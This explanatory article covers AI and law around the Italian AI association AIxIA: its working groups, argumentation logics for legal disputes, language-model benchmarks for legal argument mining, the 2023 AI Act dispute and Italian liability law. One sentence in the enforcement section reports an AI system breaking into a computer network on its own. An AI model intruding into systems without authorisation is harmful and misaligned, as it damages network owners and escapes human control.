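# Artificial intelligence and law in the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence (AIxIA)

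## AIxIA, its working groups and the question of a group on law

The Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence (Associazione Italiana per l'Intelligenza Artificiale, or AIxIA) is Italy's scientific society for AI research. Some of its work is done in working groups, each of which brings together researchers on one subject. In August 2026, its website listed twelve working groups, none of them on law. Several leading Italian scholars of AI and law are listed as members of the working group on argumentation.

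Researchers and university professors founded AIxIA in 1988 as a non-profit society. It publishes a journal, *Intelligenza Artificiale*, holds a yearly scientific conference, gives prizes and grants to young researchers and belongs to the European Association for Artificial Intelligence. AIxIA (2026) announced on 13 January that its new board had elected Andrea Orlandini president. Orlandini works on automated planning and human–robot interaction at the National Research Council (CNR), the public research body where the association has its seat. The previous president, Gianluigi Greco, had become rector of the University of Calabria. All six members of the presidency committee have technical backgrounds, ranging from multi-agent systems to bank computing. The treasurer, Roberto Micalizio, comes closest to law with his research on software that is "accountable by design".

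One half of the research field of AI and law models legal knowledge and reasoning by computer. For example, a program might store a statute's rules and exceptions and use them to work out whether someone has a duty to pay. The other half studies how law should treat AI, including who is responsible for the damage when an autonomous system makes a mistake. The field has its own learned society, the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law. Giovanni Sartor, who teaches legal informatics in Bologna and Florence, is a past president, according to his European University Institute staff profile, *Giovanni Sartor*. Italian researchers in the field therefore have an obvious society to join outside AIxIA, which may partly explain why no group on law appears within it.

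AIxIA's constitution, the *Statuto*, would not prevent it from forming a working group on law. The *Statuto* commits the association to promoting research on AI and its applications, and includes support for policy-making among its activities. Membership is open to people with a professional or personal interest in those aims, so lawyers and judges can apply.

### How a working group operates

Under AIxIA's *Regolamento*, its internal rules, the board can create a working group on its own initiative or on a reasoned request from at least ten members, and it decides what the group will cover. Any member can join by telling the board of their interest. The board appoints one or more coordinators, who must present the group's activities at least once a year and submit a detailed report. A group has no financial autonomy. The board dissolves it when its work is finished or when it has been inactive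 for a year.

An older version of the rules, AIxIA's *Regolamento della Associazione Italiana di Intelligenza Artificiale* (2018), gave the groups less independence. Each had a single coordinator with a two-year term and needed the board's permission before publishing anything.

A typical group has a web page, a list of members and a workshop at the annual conference. The group on AI for an ageing society, for example, ran its workshop alongside the conference in 2021, 2022 and 2023, according to its AIxIA page, *AIxAS*. AIxIA's *Call for Workshop Proposals* set the rules for the 2026 conference, scheduled for 5 to 9 October in Perugia. Organisers of a workshop that was traditionally part of the conference could announce that they meant to hold it again, stating only its length in hours, the expected number of submissions and any changes from earlier editions. Organisers of new workshops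 had to send a proposal of up to four pages, with a description of the theme, the organisers' experience and a first list of reviewers.

A half-day workshop was expected to attract at least five submissions, and a full-day workshop at least eight. If a workshop received fewer, the chairs could cancel it or merge it with another. Organisers handled peer review themselves, and AIxIA preferred them to publish the papers in its own series within CEUR Workshop Proceedings, an open-access outlet for computer science workshops.

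AIxIA also invited proposals from research groups and individuals without a working group. A few scholars expecting five papers could have applied to hold a half-day workshop on AI and law. The subject can therefore be on the programme without a group of its own, although an established workshop can return more easily each year.

### The twelve groups and what the list proves

The twelve groups are:

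- Argumentation in AI
- Knowledge representation and automated reasoning (RCRA)
- Machine learning and data mining
- Natural language processing
- Autonomous agents and multi-agent systems (MAS-AIxIA)
- Economic paradigms and strategic reasoning
- AI and robotics (AIRO)
- AI and cybersecurity
- AI for healthcare
- AI for an ageing society (AIxAS)
- AI for cultural heritage
- BPMItaly, on business process management

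Some of these groups study a branch of AI, while others study a field in which people use it, such as healthcare or cultural heritage. Law would fit among the second kind, so the way AIxIA divides up the discipline does not explain its absence. AIxIA's menu listed the same twelve groups in April 2024 and November 2025.

The menu has omitted at least one group, FIL-AIxIA, which covers the philosophical aspects of AI and has its own page on the site. AIxIA lists two coordinators there, Fabrizio Giacomelli of the company Mediavoice and Silvano Tagliagambe of the University of Sassari. The eighteen listed members include Greco and another former president, Piero Poccianti. The page also advertises an online event on 1 April 2025, when Greco still led the association. The group was missing from the menu seven months later and again in August 2026. A less prominent group on law could therefore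 also exist without appearing in the menu.

AIxIA's *Verbale della riunione del Direttivo del 13 6 2011* (2011) records a decision to prepare a call for new working groups. Three sets of board minutes from 2018 do not mention a group on law. In May, law came up as a matter of compliance, when the board ratified a privacy policy revised for the EU's new data protection rules (AIxIA's *Verbale della riunione del Direttivo dell’AI\*IA del giorno 31 Maggio 2018* (2018)). In September the board discussed whom to put forward for a ministry's task force of thirty AI experts (AIxIA's *Verbale della riunione del Direttivo dell’AI\*IA del giorno 28 Settembre 2018* (2018)). In November Chiara Ghidini, now a vice-president, asked for a separate board meeting on the working groups, and the board agreed (AIxIA's *Verbale della riunione del Direttivo dell’AI\*IA del giorno 20 Novembre 2018* (2018)). If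 that meeting took place, its minutes would be a natural place to look for a law group that had lapsed.

Web searches for a law group in the association's older bulletins and in the CVs of Italian scholars of AI and law found no mention of one. This is weak evidence for the early decades, because a defunct group may be recorded only in a conference programme or in the association's periodical, for which the older rules encouraged coordinators to write short notes on their groups. AIxIA could probably settle the matter from its own files. Its *Download* index of documents includes board minutes from 2010 to 2022, and the statute entitles every member to consult approved minutes.

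The association's dealings with parliament are a better indication for recent years. When a committee of the Chamber of Deputies asked about AI and employment, the board replied in AIxIA's *Rapporto tra intelligenza artificiale e mondo del lavoro* (2024). A year later, another committee asked for comments on a bill about AI in electronic commerce. Greco, Orlandini and Poccianti (2025) replied in *Audizione AIxIA sulla Proposta di Legge Nr. 1940* as president, coordinator of the scientific board and board member respectively. An active working group on law would have been an obvious choice to write a memorandum on draft legislation. Together with the menus, this makes it unlikely that AIxIA has had an active one since early 2024. It may still have had a group earlier, or have a dormant one that the board never dissolved.

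### Bodies with similar names

An Italian group called "Intelligenza Artificiale e Diritto" (artificial intelligence and law) belongs not to AIxIA but to the Osservatori per la Giustizia Civile, a network in which judges, lawyers and scholars develop proposals for running the civil courts. *Governare l'IA nella giustizia italiana* (Contini, 2026) traces the group to 2018, when the Milan lawyer Silvia Toffoletto and the Milan judge Elena Riva Crugnola raised the subject in two of the network's existing groups, on data protection and on Europe. The initiative gained force at the network's national assembly in Reggio Calabria in June 2019, and regular monitoring of AI in the justice system followed. Francesco Contini, a researcher at the CNR, says the group played an essential part in collecting and analysing the information for his study of the courts. Its members work in or study the courts,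 whereas AIxIA's groups consist mainly of people who build and study AI systems.

Astrid, an Italian foundation that studies public institutions, set up a working group on the legal aspects of AI. Its programme, which Donati (2020) laid out in *La rivoluzione dell’intelligenza artificiale*, gives a fair idea of what a law group in AIxIA might take on. The programme starts from a gap in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 lets people object to decisions based solely on automated processing, but it doesn't apply once a human has contributed in some way, and it has wide exceptions even for fully automated decisions. Donati therefore asks what protects people in the many remaining cases, and how anyone can check the reasoning of a machine-learning system whose criteria are opaque. This is pressing for public bodies because Italian administrative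 judges have held that an authority must be able to explain the logic of an algorithm it uses and may not delegate discretionary choices to it.

AI also complicates liability. Italian contract law ties damages to what the parties could foresee, but an AI system may make a decision that its programmers never imagined, and with open-source software it can be hard to identify the programmers. Some scholars have proposed solving this by giving AI systems legal personality, which Donati treats as an open question.

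The programme also covers software that predicts the outcome of lawsuits. Donati's example is an algorithm from University College London that drew on 584 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights and predicted whether the court would find a violation with up to 79% success, using statistics rather than simulating legal reasoning. Donati worries that if such forecasts prove reliable, a company director who sues against the odds, or a lawyer who picks an unpromising defence, may have to justify departing from them, and the prediction would gradually become a standard of prudent conduct. These questions concern the legal treatment and effects of AI. The programme leaves aside the other half of the field, the modelling of legal reasoning by computer, where AIxIA's researchers have more to offer.

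Ital-IA is an Italian AI conference separate from AIxIA's own, though the two are easily confused. Its 2023 edition in Pisa included the *Workshop Legal and Ethical design of Trustworthy AI systems*, with talks on meaningful human control and on the proposed AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Sartor chaired the workshop with Carlo Casonato of the University of Trento and Adriano Fabris of the University of Pisa. Sartor is listed as a member of AIxIA's Argumentation Group, but the workshop was not an activity of that group or of the association.

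### Where legal questions come up inside AIxIA

FIL-AIxIA has the remit closest to regulation. Its aims include studying privacy, surveillance, accountability for automated decisions and the effect of AI on employment, and bringing legal experts together with philosophers, computer scientists and social scientists. Law is one part of a broad programme that also covers the technological singularity and teacher training. The only event on its page, in April 2025, was a general discussion of what intelligence and AI are.

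The fourth edition of BEWARE, a workshop on bias, risk and explainability, was planned for the Perugia conference. The organisers say that current AI applications are full of biases and "legal difficulties", and look to logic for a remedy. Rules written in a logical language are easy for people to read and can express cause and effect, so a system that reasons with them can in principle show why it reached a decision. BEWARE (2026) lists the Italian Society for the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence among its supporters. Law plays a small part in the plan. The call for papers, *CfP BEWARE-26 co-located with AIxIA 2026 (Perugia, 6-9 October 2026)* (Lisi, 2026), invites computer scientists, philosophers, economists and sociologists but does not mention lawyers, and none of its ten suggested topics is legal. Some would still interest a lawyer, such as normative principles for fair AI and methods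 for verifying that a system behaves ethically. Francesca Alessandra Lisi, one of the four organisers, sat on AIxIA's board in 2018, but the call presents BEWARE as a joint workshop and does not attribute it to any working group.

The Argumentation Group has the strongest link with AI and law, through both its subject and its members. It studies how a system can reach and explain a decision by weighing arguments that attack one another, which resembles a legal dispute between two parties. AIxIA's page for the group, *Argumentation in Artificial Intelligence*, lists law as a field of application and Sartor, Antonino Rotolo and Guido Governatori as members.

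## Legal reasoning and argumentation, from expert systems to language models

Italian research on law and computers is twenty years older than AIxIA. In 1968 the CNR founded the Istituto per la Documentazione Giuridica (Institute for Legal Documentation) in Florence. Databases were the first practical success, according to Taddei Elmi's *L’Informatica Giuridica dall’IDG all’IGSG attraverso l’ITTIG* (2022). In 1973 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, launched a search system that the manufacturer Univac had developed with the court's computing centre.

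Expert systems, which multiplied in the 1980s, were supposed to produce something new, such as a legal opinion, rather than retrieve stored documents as a database does. Their builders wrote legal norms as logical statements, and the programs applied them to the facts by syllogism. For example, given the rule that whoever delivers late must pay damages and the fact that a seller delivered late, a program would derive that the seller must pay damages.

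Taddei Elmi, an emeritus researcher at the CNR, sees the main difficulty in the step before the syllogism, when someone has to decide whether the facts fall under the rule. This takes interpretation as well as logic. Legislators sometimes make it easier by replacing a quality with a number, as when the law sets an age of adulthood to stand for physical and mental maturity. A program can check a person's age, but the law sets no such number for good faith.

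Exceptions cause a separate problem because, in classical logic, a new fact can never cancel a conclusion. The programmer therefore has to write every exception into the rule in advance, and rewrite the rule whenever a court or parliament adds one. In response, scholars of AI and law developed logics in which a better argument can overturn a conclusion.

### Arguments, exceptions and duties

Suppose a buyer sues a seller over a late delivery. The case turns on three arguments:

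- A: the seller must pay damages for late delivery.
- B: a strike excuses the delay.
- C: the union had announced the strike before the parties signed the contract.

B attacks A because an excused delay creates no liability. C attacks B because a seller who could foresee the strike can't use it as an excuse. Computational argumentation then uses only the pattern of attacks.

The most cautious way to decide which arguments to accept is to compute the "grounded extension". Start with nothing, then accept an argument if the arguments accepted so far attack every one of its attackers. Repeat until nothing changes:

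1. C has no attackers, so it passes at once. A has to wait, because B attacks it and no accepted argument attacks B yet.
2. C, now accepted, attacks B. That deals with A's only attacker, so A passes too.
3. B still fails, because nothing attacks C. The set stays at A and C, and the seller must pay.

Without C, nothing attacks B, so B is accepted in the first round and A never is. The grounded extension contains only B, and the seller owes nothing. The outcome depends on the date of an announcement, even though A and B stay the same.

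If two arguments attack each other and nothing else bears on them, the grounded extension contains neither. Lawyers often break such ties with priorities, for example by preferring a specific rule to a general one. Defeasible rules make these priorities explicit. The strike case needs four rules:

- r1: late delivery ⇒ damages
- r2: strike ⇒ excuse
- r3: strike announced before signing ⇒ no excuse
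- r4: excuse ⇒ no damages

Here r3 is stronger than r2, and r4 is stronger than r1. To prove a conclusion, one needs a rule whose conditions hold, and every rule for the opposite must either have a condition that fails or be defeated by a stronger rule. When all the facts are present, r3 defeats r2, so the seller has no excuse. r4 therefore doesn't apply, and r1 makes the seller pay. Without the announcement, r3 doesn't apply, so r2 gives the seller an excuse and r4 defeats r1.

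These rules treat damages as a plain fact, but a normative system also has to represent duties, which people can break. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) uses a logic that marks conclusions as obligatory, forbidden or permitted. In such a logic, the contract creates an obligation to deliver on time. Late delivery breaches that obligation but doesn't make it false, and the breach creates a compensatory obligation to pay damages. Failure to pay could create a further duty, such as paying interest. A valid excuse would give the seller permission not to pay.

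### The Argumentation Group and its legal scholars

AIxIA's Argumentation Group works on models of this kind. AIxIA lists Stefano Bistarelli of the University of Perugia, Massimiliano Giacomin of the University of Brescia and Andrea Pazienza of the company A3K as its coordinators, along with 41 other members. The group's workshop, AI^3, took place alongside the association's conference every year from the first edition in Bari in 2017 to the eighth in Bolzano in 2024.

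In July 2026 the group's page listed no later edition, but the page may be out of date, since it also gave old affiliations for at least two members, Governatori and Marco Lippi.

Sartor and his Bologna colleague Rotolo study the logic of norms and precedents, and Governatori specialises in defeasible logic. Serena Villata of the CNRS, France's national research organisation, has written with Governatori and Rotolo on modelling debates about legislation. Computer scientists Lippi and Paolo Torroni have worked with legal scholars on extracting arguments from text. These researchers' papers, including those below, are their own work and not AIxIA's or the group's. Many of their co-authors are not on the group's list.

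### Explanations that survive new facts

A legal argument that prevails now may fail when the other side introduces new facts. *Stable Normative Explanations* (Di Florio, Governatori, Rotolo and Sartor, 2023) aims to identify the explanations that would survive new facts. It reformulates a notion of stability from defeasible logic in terms of arguments and attacks.

Their example concerns credit business. The law forbids it in general but allows it for anyone with a licence, and for an employee acting for an employer who has one. A banned person may not do it at all, and insolvency leads to a ban. Suppose someone has a licence but is insolvent. There is then one argument that they may do credit business, because they have a licence, and another that they may not, because their insolvency leads to a ban. The rule on bans outranks the rule on licences, so the prohibition stands.

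In the paper, an explanation is a smallest set of arguments that justifies the conclusion. It is stable if it still justifies the conclusion when any consistent set of facts relevant under the rules is added. The explanation from insolvency is stable because none of the rules outranks the ban. The licence can't provide a stable explanation for the opposite conclusion. A court that knew only about the licence would allow the business, but evidence of insolvency would reverse the result.

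Di Florio and colleagues build up the accepted arguments in rounds, much as in the strike example, but they also examine the steps within each argument. Neutralising an attacking argument requires attacking one of its intermediate steps. In the strike example, the seller's defence is that the strike provides an excuse, and that the excuse removes liability. The announcement of the strike attacks the excuse.

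Checking whether an explanation is stable is much harder than applying the rules. A computer can work out what follows from given facts in a time that grows polynomially with the size of the rule set. Deciding stability is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. A single set of extra facts is enough to show that an explanation is unstable, but confirming stability means ruling out every such set. Thirty extra facts, each present or absent, can be combined in more than a billion ways.

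The second half of the paper links arguments to duties. A conclusion counts as an obligation if the arguments justify it, and if they don't, its opposite counts as permitted. The paper proves that a standard type of semantics for obligation can represent this link, along with stable explanations.

Proofs and the five-rule credit example support the method, but it was not tested on a real dispute. Stability also protects only against new facts. The rules stay fixed, so an opponent could still win by proposing a different reading of the statute or citing a rule that nobody had encoded.

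### Precedents as classifiers

Lawyers also argue from earlier cases. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini, Rotolo and Sartor, 2022) connects this practice with the logic of classifiers, programs that assign a category to each combination of features. The paper starts from a theory by the philosopher John Horty, which describes a case as a set of factors, each favouring one side.

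In their example, a company accuses a competitor of misusing its trade secrets. Three factors favour the plaintiff: the defendant deceived the plaintiff, the defendant bribed an employee, or the plaintiff took security measures. Three favour the defendant: the information was available elsewhere, the product was open to reverse engineering, or the plaintiff had disclosed the secret voluntarily. There are two precedents:

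| | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Winner and court's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| First precedent | deception, security measures | available elsewhere, disclosure | plaintiff, because of deception |
| Second precedent | bribery | available elsewhere, disclosure | defendant, because of disclosure |

Suppose that a new case involves deception and security measures, and that the information was available elsewhere. The plaintiff must win, because deception outweighed both availability and disclosure in the first precedent, so it must also outweigh availability alone. If the judge must instead weigh bribery against reverse engineering, neither precedent settles the case and the judge may decide for either side.

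The court's stated reason affects how far its decision binds later courts. If the first court had given no reason, its decision would show only that deception and security measures together outweighed the other side, and it would not bind a court hearing a case of deception in which the plaintiff had taken no security measures.

Liu and colleagues prove that a set of precedents is consistent exactly when some classifier can reproduce it under two conditions. The classifier must cover every combination of factors, 64 in this example, though it may leave some outcomes open. If it decides for a party, it must also never decide against that party in a case where the party's position is stronger. This suggests a test for software that predicts judgments. If a program predicts a win for the plaintiff, but predicts a loss when the only change is an extra factor in the plaintiff's favour, no consistent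 set of precedents can justify both predictions.

The same logic yields two kinds of explanation. One identifies features that guarantee the result. In the first precedent, these are that the defendant used deception and that the product could not be reverse-engineered. The other identifies a change that would have reversed the result. In the second precedent, the plaintiff would have won if the defendant had also used deception.

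The theory assumes that earlier decisions don't contradict one another, but real courts can't guarantee this. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) therefore adds the date of each decision and the rank of the court. For example, if the UK Supreme Court rules for a plaintiff and later rules against a plaintiff with a stronger case, the later decision overrules the earlier one, which no longer binds lower courts.

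The model uses the court hierarchy of England and Wales, though users could define a different one. It is presented as a theoretical basis for future verification tools. In Italy, however, earlier judgments are generally persuasive rather than binding, so a forecast that departs from them is not necessarily legally wrong.

### AMELIA and argument mining

These models require arguments and factors as input, which someone has to find in long judgments. Argument mining is meant to automate this search. Giulia Grundler and colleagues created AMELIA to test how well language models can do it in Italian. AMELIA uses 225 decisions on value added tax. *Legal Argument Mining*, by Liepiņa, Galloni and colleagues, reports that they came from regional tax commissions between 2010 and 2022.

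A model has to classify each passage as a premise or a conclusion, and each premise as factual, legal or both. For legal premises, it must also identify the pattern of reasoning, such as applying a rule, following a precedent or interpreting a text.

*Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (Nissim, Croce and colleagues, 2025) reports results for four open-weight models, each given a few worked examples in its prompt. Sartor and Torroni are among the paper's many authors, but the project belongs to the Italian Association for Computational Linguistics, not AIxIA. The scores below are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed and wrong labels, and gives rare labels the same weight as common ones.

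| Model | Premise or conclusion | Type of premise | Pattern of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| ANITA 8B | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Minerva 7B | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

Without examples, the largest model's scores fell to 0.71 on premises and conclusions and to 0.42 on patterns of reasoning. Even with examples, it misread a plain conclusion that the court should allow a cross-appeal. It also mistook the application of rules for interpretation. The smaller models often failed to follow the instructions and repeated the answer format.

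All four models date from 2024, and the best current ones are far stronger. Searches found no AMELIA scores for newer models, so the table probably understates what is possible now. In a related experiment, Giacchetta and Bernardi (2025) had GPT-4o sort arguments from Court of Cassation rulings into six types of legal reasoning. They found the model useful for preparing texts but limited in performance.

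AMELIA labels passages one at a time and does not record the links between them, so even a perfect score on it would not produce a map of attacks like the one in the strike example. Researchers have added such links to Demosthenes, a corpus of 40 judgments by the EU's Court of Justice on tax-related state aid. *A Multi-Agent LLM Pipeline for Legal Argument Mining* (Banihashemi, Grundler and Galassi, 2026) uses this corpus to test a chain of AI agents, each with a separate task. When the agents had to rely on one another's output, early mistakes made the later results much worse.

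### Translating the law into rules

The main advantage of formal models is that people can check the reasons behind a result. A judge who doubts the result in the strike case can see that it depends on r3 and on the date of the announcement. But someone first has to write the rules, and Horner and colleagues put the pace of an experienced coder at four to five pages a day, with a serious risk of burnout.

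Language models could speed this up. Horner, Governatori and colleagues used several to translate the complaint-handling rules in an Australian telecommunications code into defeasible rules. They report promising agreement with versions by human experts, but also errors that a lawyer would need to catch. One translation listed the situations in which a company may close a complaint but left out the basic duty to keep it open. Others joined conditions with "and" where the code meant "or".

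*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a small test in which a model turned four statements into code. Three of the programs ran and passed as correct, but were wrong. One measured a satellite's distance from the International Space Station along the Earth's surface, ignoring altitude. The paper concludes that a model can save an expert time by proposing a draft, but that people must test the draft on cases with known answers.

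A translator also needs the right version of the law. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites a study in which language models got only half of the steps exactly right when asked to incorporate amendments into German statutes. In another study it cites, nine models strongly favoured the newer law when tested on Chinese judgments from around the introduction of the Civil Code. This bias is a serious weakness for court work, where judges often have to apply the law in force when the events took place.

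More capable models should make fewer of these mistakes, but they will still have to choose between defensible readings of a text. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine frontier models formalise ten provisions of EU law. For each pair of versions that could be compared, a program searched for every combination of facts on which the two gave different answers. Even versions with very similar structures gave different answers in many cases. For Article 5 of the AI Act, the versions were evenly split on whether it bans a system that uses biometric data to sort people by race for law enforcement, a question on which legal commentators also disagree.

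The study doesn't show which models were right, and it relied on another language model to match concepts across versions. It does show that formalisation lets a lawyer see exactly where two readings diverge. The lawyer can then choose one and apply it consistently, whereas free-text answers from a language model need checking every time. Drafting with a model saves work only if a lawyer can check the draft faster than an experienced coder can write those four or five pages.

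## Regulation and liability, 2023 to 2026

On 26 November 2023, AIxIA signed an open letter to the Italian government, *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi* (2023), while negotiators in Brussels were settling the final text of the AI Act. The signatories wanted binding rules for the large models behind generative AI. About a week earlier, Italy had publicly opposed such rules together with France and Germany.

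### The dispute of November 2023

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI according to the risk of each use. A tool for sorting job applications would face strict requirements, and a spam filter almost none. The proposal had no rules for foundation models, which a developer trains on huge amounts of data and other companies adapt to many tasks. The European Parliament wanted to add some. Spain, which was chairing the member states' side of the talks, suggested a compromise with two tiers of rules, with stricter duties for the most powerful models.

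Ministers from Italy, France and Germany discussed the matter in Rome on 30 October, according to the Italian Parliament's *Conferenza sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2024). The three governments then set out their position in a short paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They held that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology. They rejected the two tiers and any "un-tested norms" for foundation models, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

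The mandatory part was a model card, a document in which the developer describes what a model can do, where it fails and how it performed in tests for bias and security. A public body could check the cards, and companies could report breaches to it. There would be no sanctions at first, but governments could introduce them later if developers repeatedly broke the code and failed to correct the problem. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called this a U-turn and said it made a compromise on tiers less likely.

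### The appeal's argument

Eight other bodies signed with AIxIA, including the Italian societies for computer vision, computational linguistics and the ethics of AI, and the national AI laboratory of CINI, a consortium of universities. More than 300 people signed as individuals, among them AIxIA's vice-presidents Davide Bacciu and Chiara Ghidini, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Sartor, Rotolo, Lippi and Torroni. Bistarelli, who coordinates the Argumentation Group, also signed as an individual, but the group itself is not on the list.

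The signatories first argued that developers disclose little about their training data, and that the models are biased, make unpredictable errors, are easily used for disinformation and can't reliably explain their answers. They then argued on economic grounds that large companies outside Europe make most of these models, while many European firms build products on them. If the law regulated only the products, small firms would bear the whole responsibility for a component they don't control.

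An Italian start-up that builds a CV-screening tool on an American model has to show that the tool is accurate and robust, because the AI Act classifies such tools as high-risk. If the tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men, the cause may be training data that the start-up has never seen. Without duties on the model's developer, the start-up would be responsible for the fault but could not demand the information needed to correct it.

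The signatories considered model cards and voluntary codes insufficient because nobody can punish a developer who ignores them. They said experience had amply shown this, but gave no examples. They also simplified the governments' plan, in which the cards were compulsory and sanctions remained possible. Their objection still holds for the initial period, when the start-up could have reported a breach but the developer would have faced no penalty.

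They made a fairly general request for "lean but certain" regulation with clear rules for generative models, and did not propose particular duties or a threshold for the most powerful ones. They diplomatically urged the government to "continue" working towards such a text, although it had just signed a document calling for the opposite.

### The case against binding rules

A model does no harm until someone uses it, and the same model may help one person write a poem and another choose between job applicants. Rules on the model burden both uses, but rules on applications can focus on hiring. Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) reported that Volker Wissing, then Germany's digital minister, argued that Europe had to regulate applications and not the technology if it wanted to compete in "the top AI league". The French developer Mistral complained about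 the cost of compliance. The day after the appeal, a group of technology industry associations objected in DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023) that the proposed rules on models had unclear scopes and definitions.

AIxIA and its co-signatories replied that exempting the developers would shift the burden to smaller firms less able to bear it, and that rules on models would therefore protect European industry.

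Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, judged that most of the possible disclosures it reviewed would have "minimal cost", because developers already collect the information for their own purposes. A few, such as describing data sources, would cost somewhat more. The estimate was informal and excluded lawyers' fees, and the centre could not confidently estimate the cost of the stricter duties for the most powerful models.

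European businesses were divided, roughly between those that build on models and those that make them. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 businesses according to AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023), favoured rules on models. Developers in the trade association DigitalEurope opposed the two-tier plan. The appeal treated European industry as having a single interest and did not discuss what the rules would cost a European developer such as Mistral.

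The Italian government shared some of the concerns raised in the appeal. According to the Italian Parliament, it had asked during the negotiations for clearly defined duties along the whole supply chain and a light burden on small firms. The disagreement was about whether the developers' share of these duties should be binding from the start.

### What the AI Act requires of model developers

Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023 that included binding rules for "general-purpose AI models", the Act's term for such models. The Italian Parliament attributes these rules to a request from the European Parliament, which had wanted them before AIxIA's appeal. The appeal was also one of several, including one from the culture sector published by FIMI, the Italian music industry federation. It would therefore be wrong to credit AIxIA with the result. Italy accepted the deal, which the member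 states' representatives approved unanimously on 2 February 2024, according to the Camera dei deputati's *L'intelligenza artificiale* (2024).

The Act covers much of what the signatories wanted:

| Concern in the appeal | Developer's duty or penalty under the Act | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy about training data | Publish a summary of the training content | All |
| Firms can't check the model inside their product | Give them documentation on its capabilities and limits | All, except open-source models without systemic risk |
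| Bias and unpredictable errors | Record test results and show them to the authorities on request | All, except open-source models without systemic risk |
| Wider harm to society | Test the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Models with systemic risk |
| Codes without sanctions | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | All |

A model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities are so advanced that failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

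Measured against the appeal, these duties leave two gaps. They do not require developers to make a model's answers explainable. They also give the Italian start-up no right to the documentation if it builds on an open-source model without systemic risk, although it can examine the published model.

The three governments lost the argument over the two tiers, but part of their proposal for codes survived. They had proposed codes as a substitute for legal duties, and a developer can follow a code of practice to show that it meets its legal duties. A developer that follows neither a code nor a recognised technical standard must prove compliance in some other way.

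### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

The duties on model developers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The office has also opened a complaints channel for companies that build on someone else's model (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The start-up with the biased CV tool can now use it to report a developer that withholds the required documentation.

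A week before enforcement began, the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems and banned some further practices, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. The duties in the table remain in the amended text, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. For now, developers of models face enforceable duties while the start-up has more time to meet the requirements for its high-risk tool, which is the reverse of what the signatories feared.

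It is less clear how strictly the AI Office will use its powers. The Tech Policy Press article *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* quotes an official saying that the office wants a "constructive dialogue" with developers. The Digital SME Alliance, which still supports stricter rules for models, criticised Europe's silence after an AI system broke into a computer network on its own.

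Complaints about excessive burdens have meanwhile shifted to high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of these systems and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. If this is right, the small firms that the appeal meant to protect still face a heavy burden, because rules on models give them better information without removing their own duties.

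### Italy's own law

Law 132/2025 came into force on 10 October 2025 and made Italy the first EU country with a comprehensive national law on AI. It has 28 articles and, according to DLA Piper's *Italy passes its own law on artificial intelligence* (2025), complements the AI Act without adding to its obligations. The law sets out general principles, names the national authorities responsible for AI and sets rules for sectors including healthcare, employment and the courts. Employers, for example, must tell their staff when they use AI in work processes. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Italy enacts Law No. 132/2025 on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as a significant expansion of transparency duties, so some employers may still see the law as adding to their obligations. Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* (2025) points out that much of the detail depends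 on later decrees, which the law gives the government broad powers to issue. AIxIA's memoranda to parliament in 2024 and 2025 dealt with other matters, namely employment and electronic commerce.

### Who pays when an automated system causes harm

Fines under the AI Act don't compensate victims, who have to bring a claim under liability law. Suppose a hospital buys software that looks for tumours on lung scans. The software misses one, the radiologist trusts it, and the patient starts treatment a year late. The patient could make a claim against three parties:

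- **The software's maker** is liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. The patient must prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them. One missed tumour is not enough to prove a defect, because no detector finds every tumour. The patient has to show that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect, for instance because it missed far more tumours than comparable products.
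- **The hospital**, which deployed the software, has a contractual duty to the patient under Italian law. The patient must prove that the late diagnosis caused harm. The hospital then has to show that it provided proper care or that something beyond its control prevented it from doing so.
- **The radiologist**, who used the software, is normally liable only for fault if employed by the hospital. The patient must prove that a competent radiologist would have noticed the tumour or distrusted the result.

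The hospital is usually the easiest party to sue, since it has to justify its own conduct and also answers for its staff. It can then try to recover the money from the maker. A pedestrian injured by a delivery robot would have no contract to rely on.

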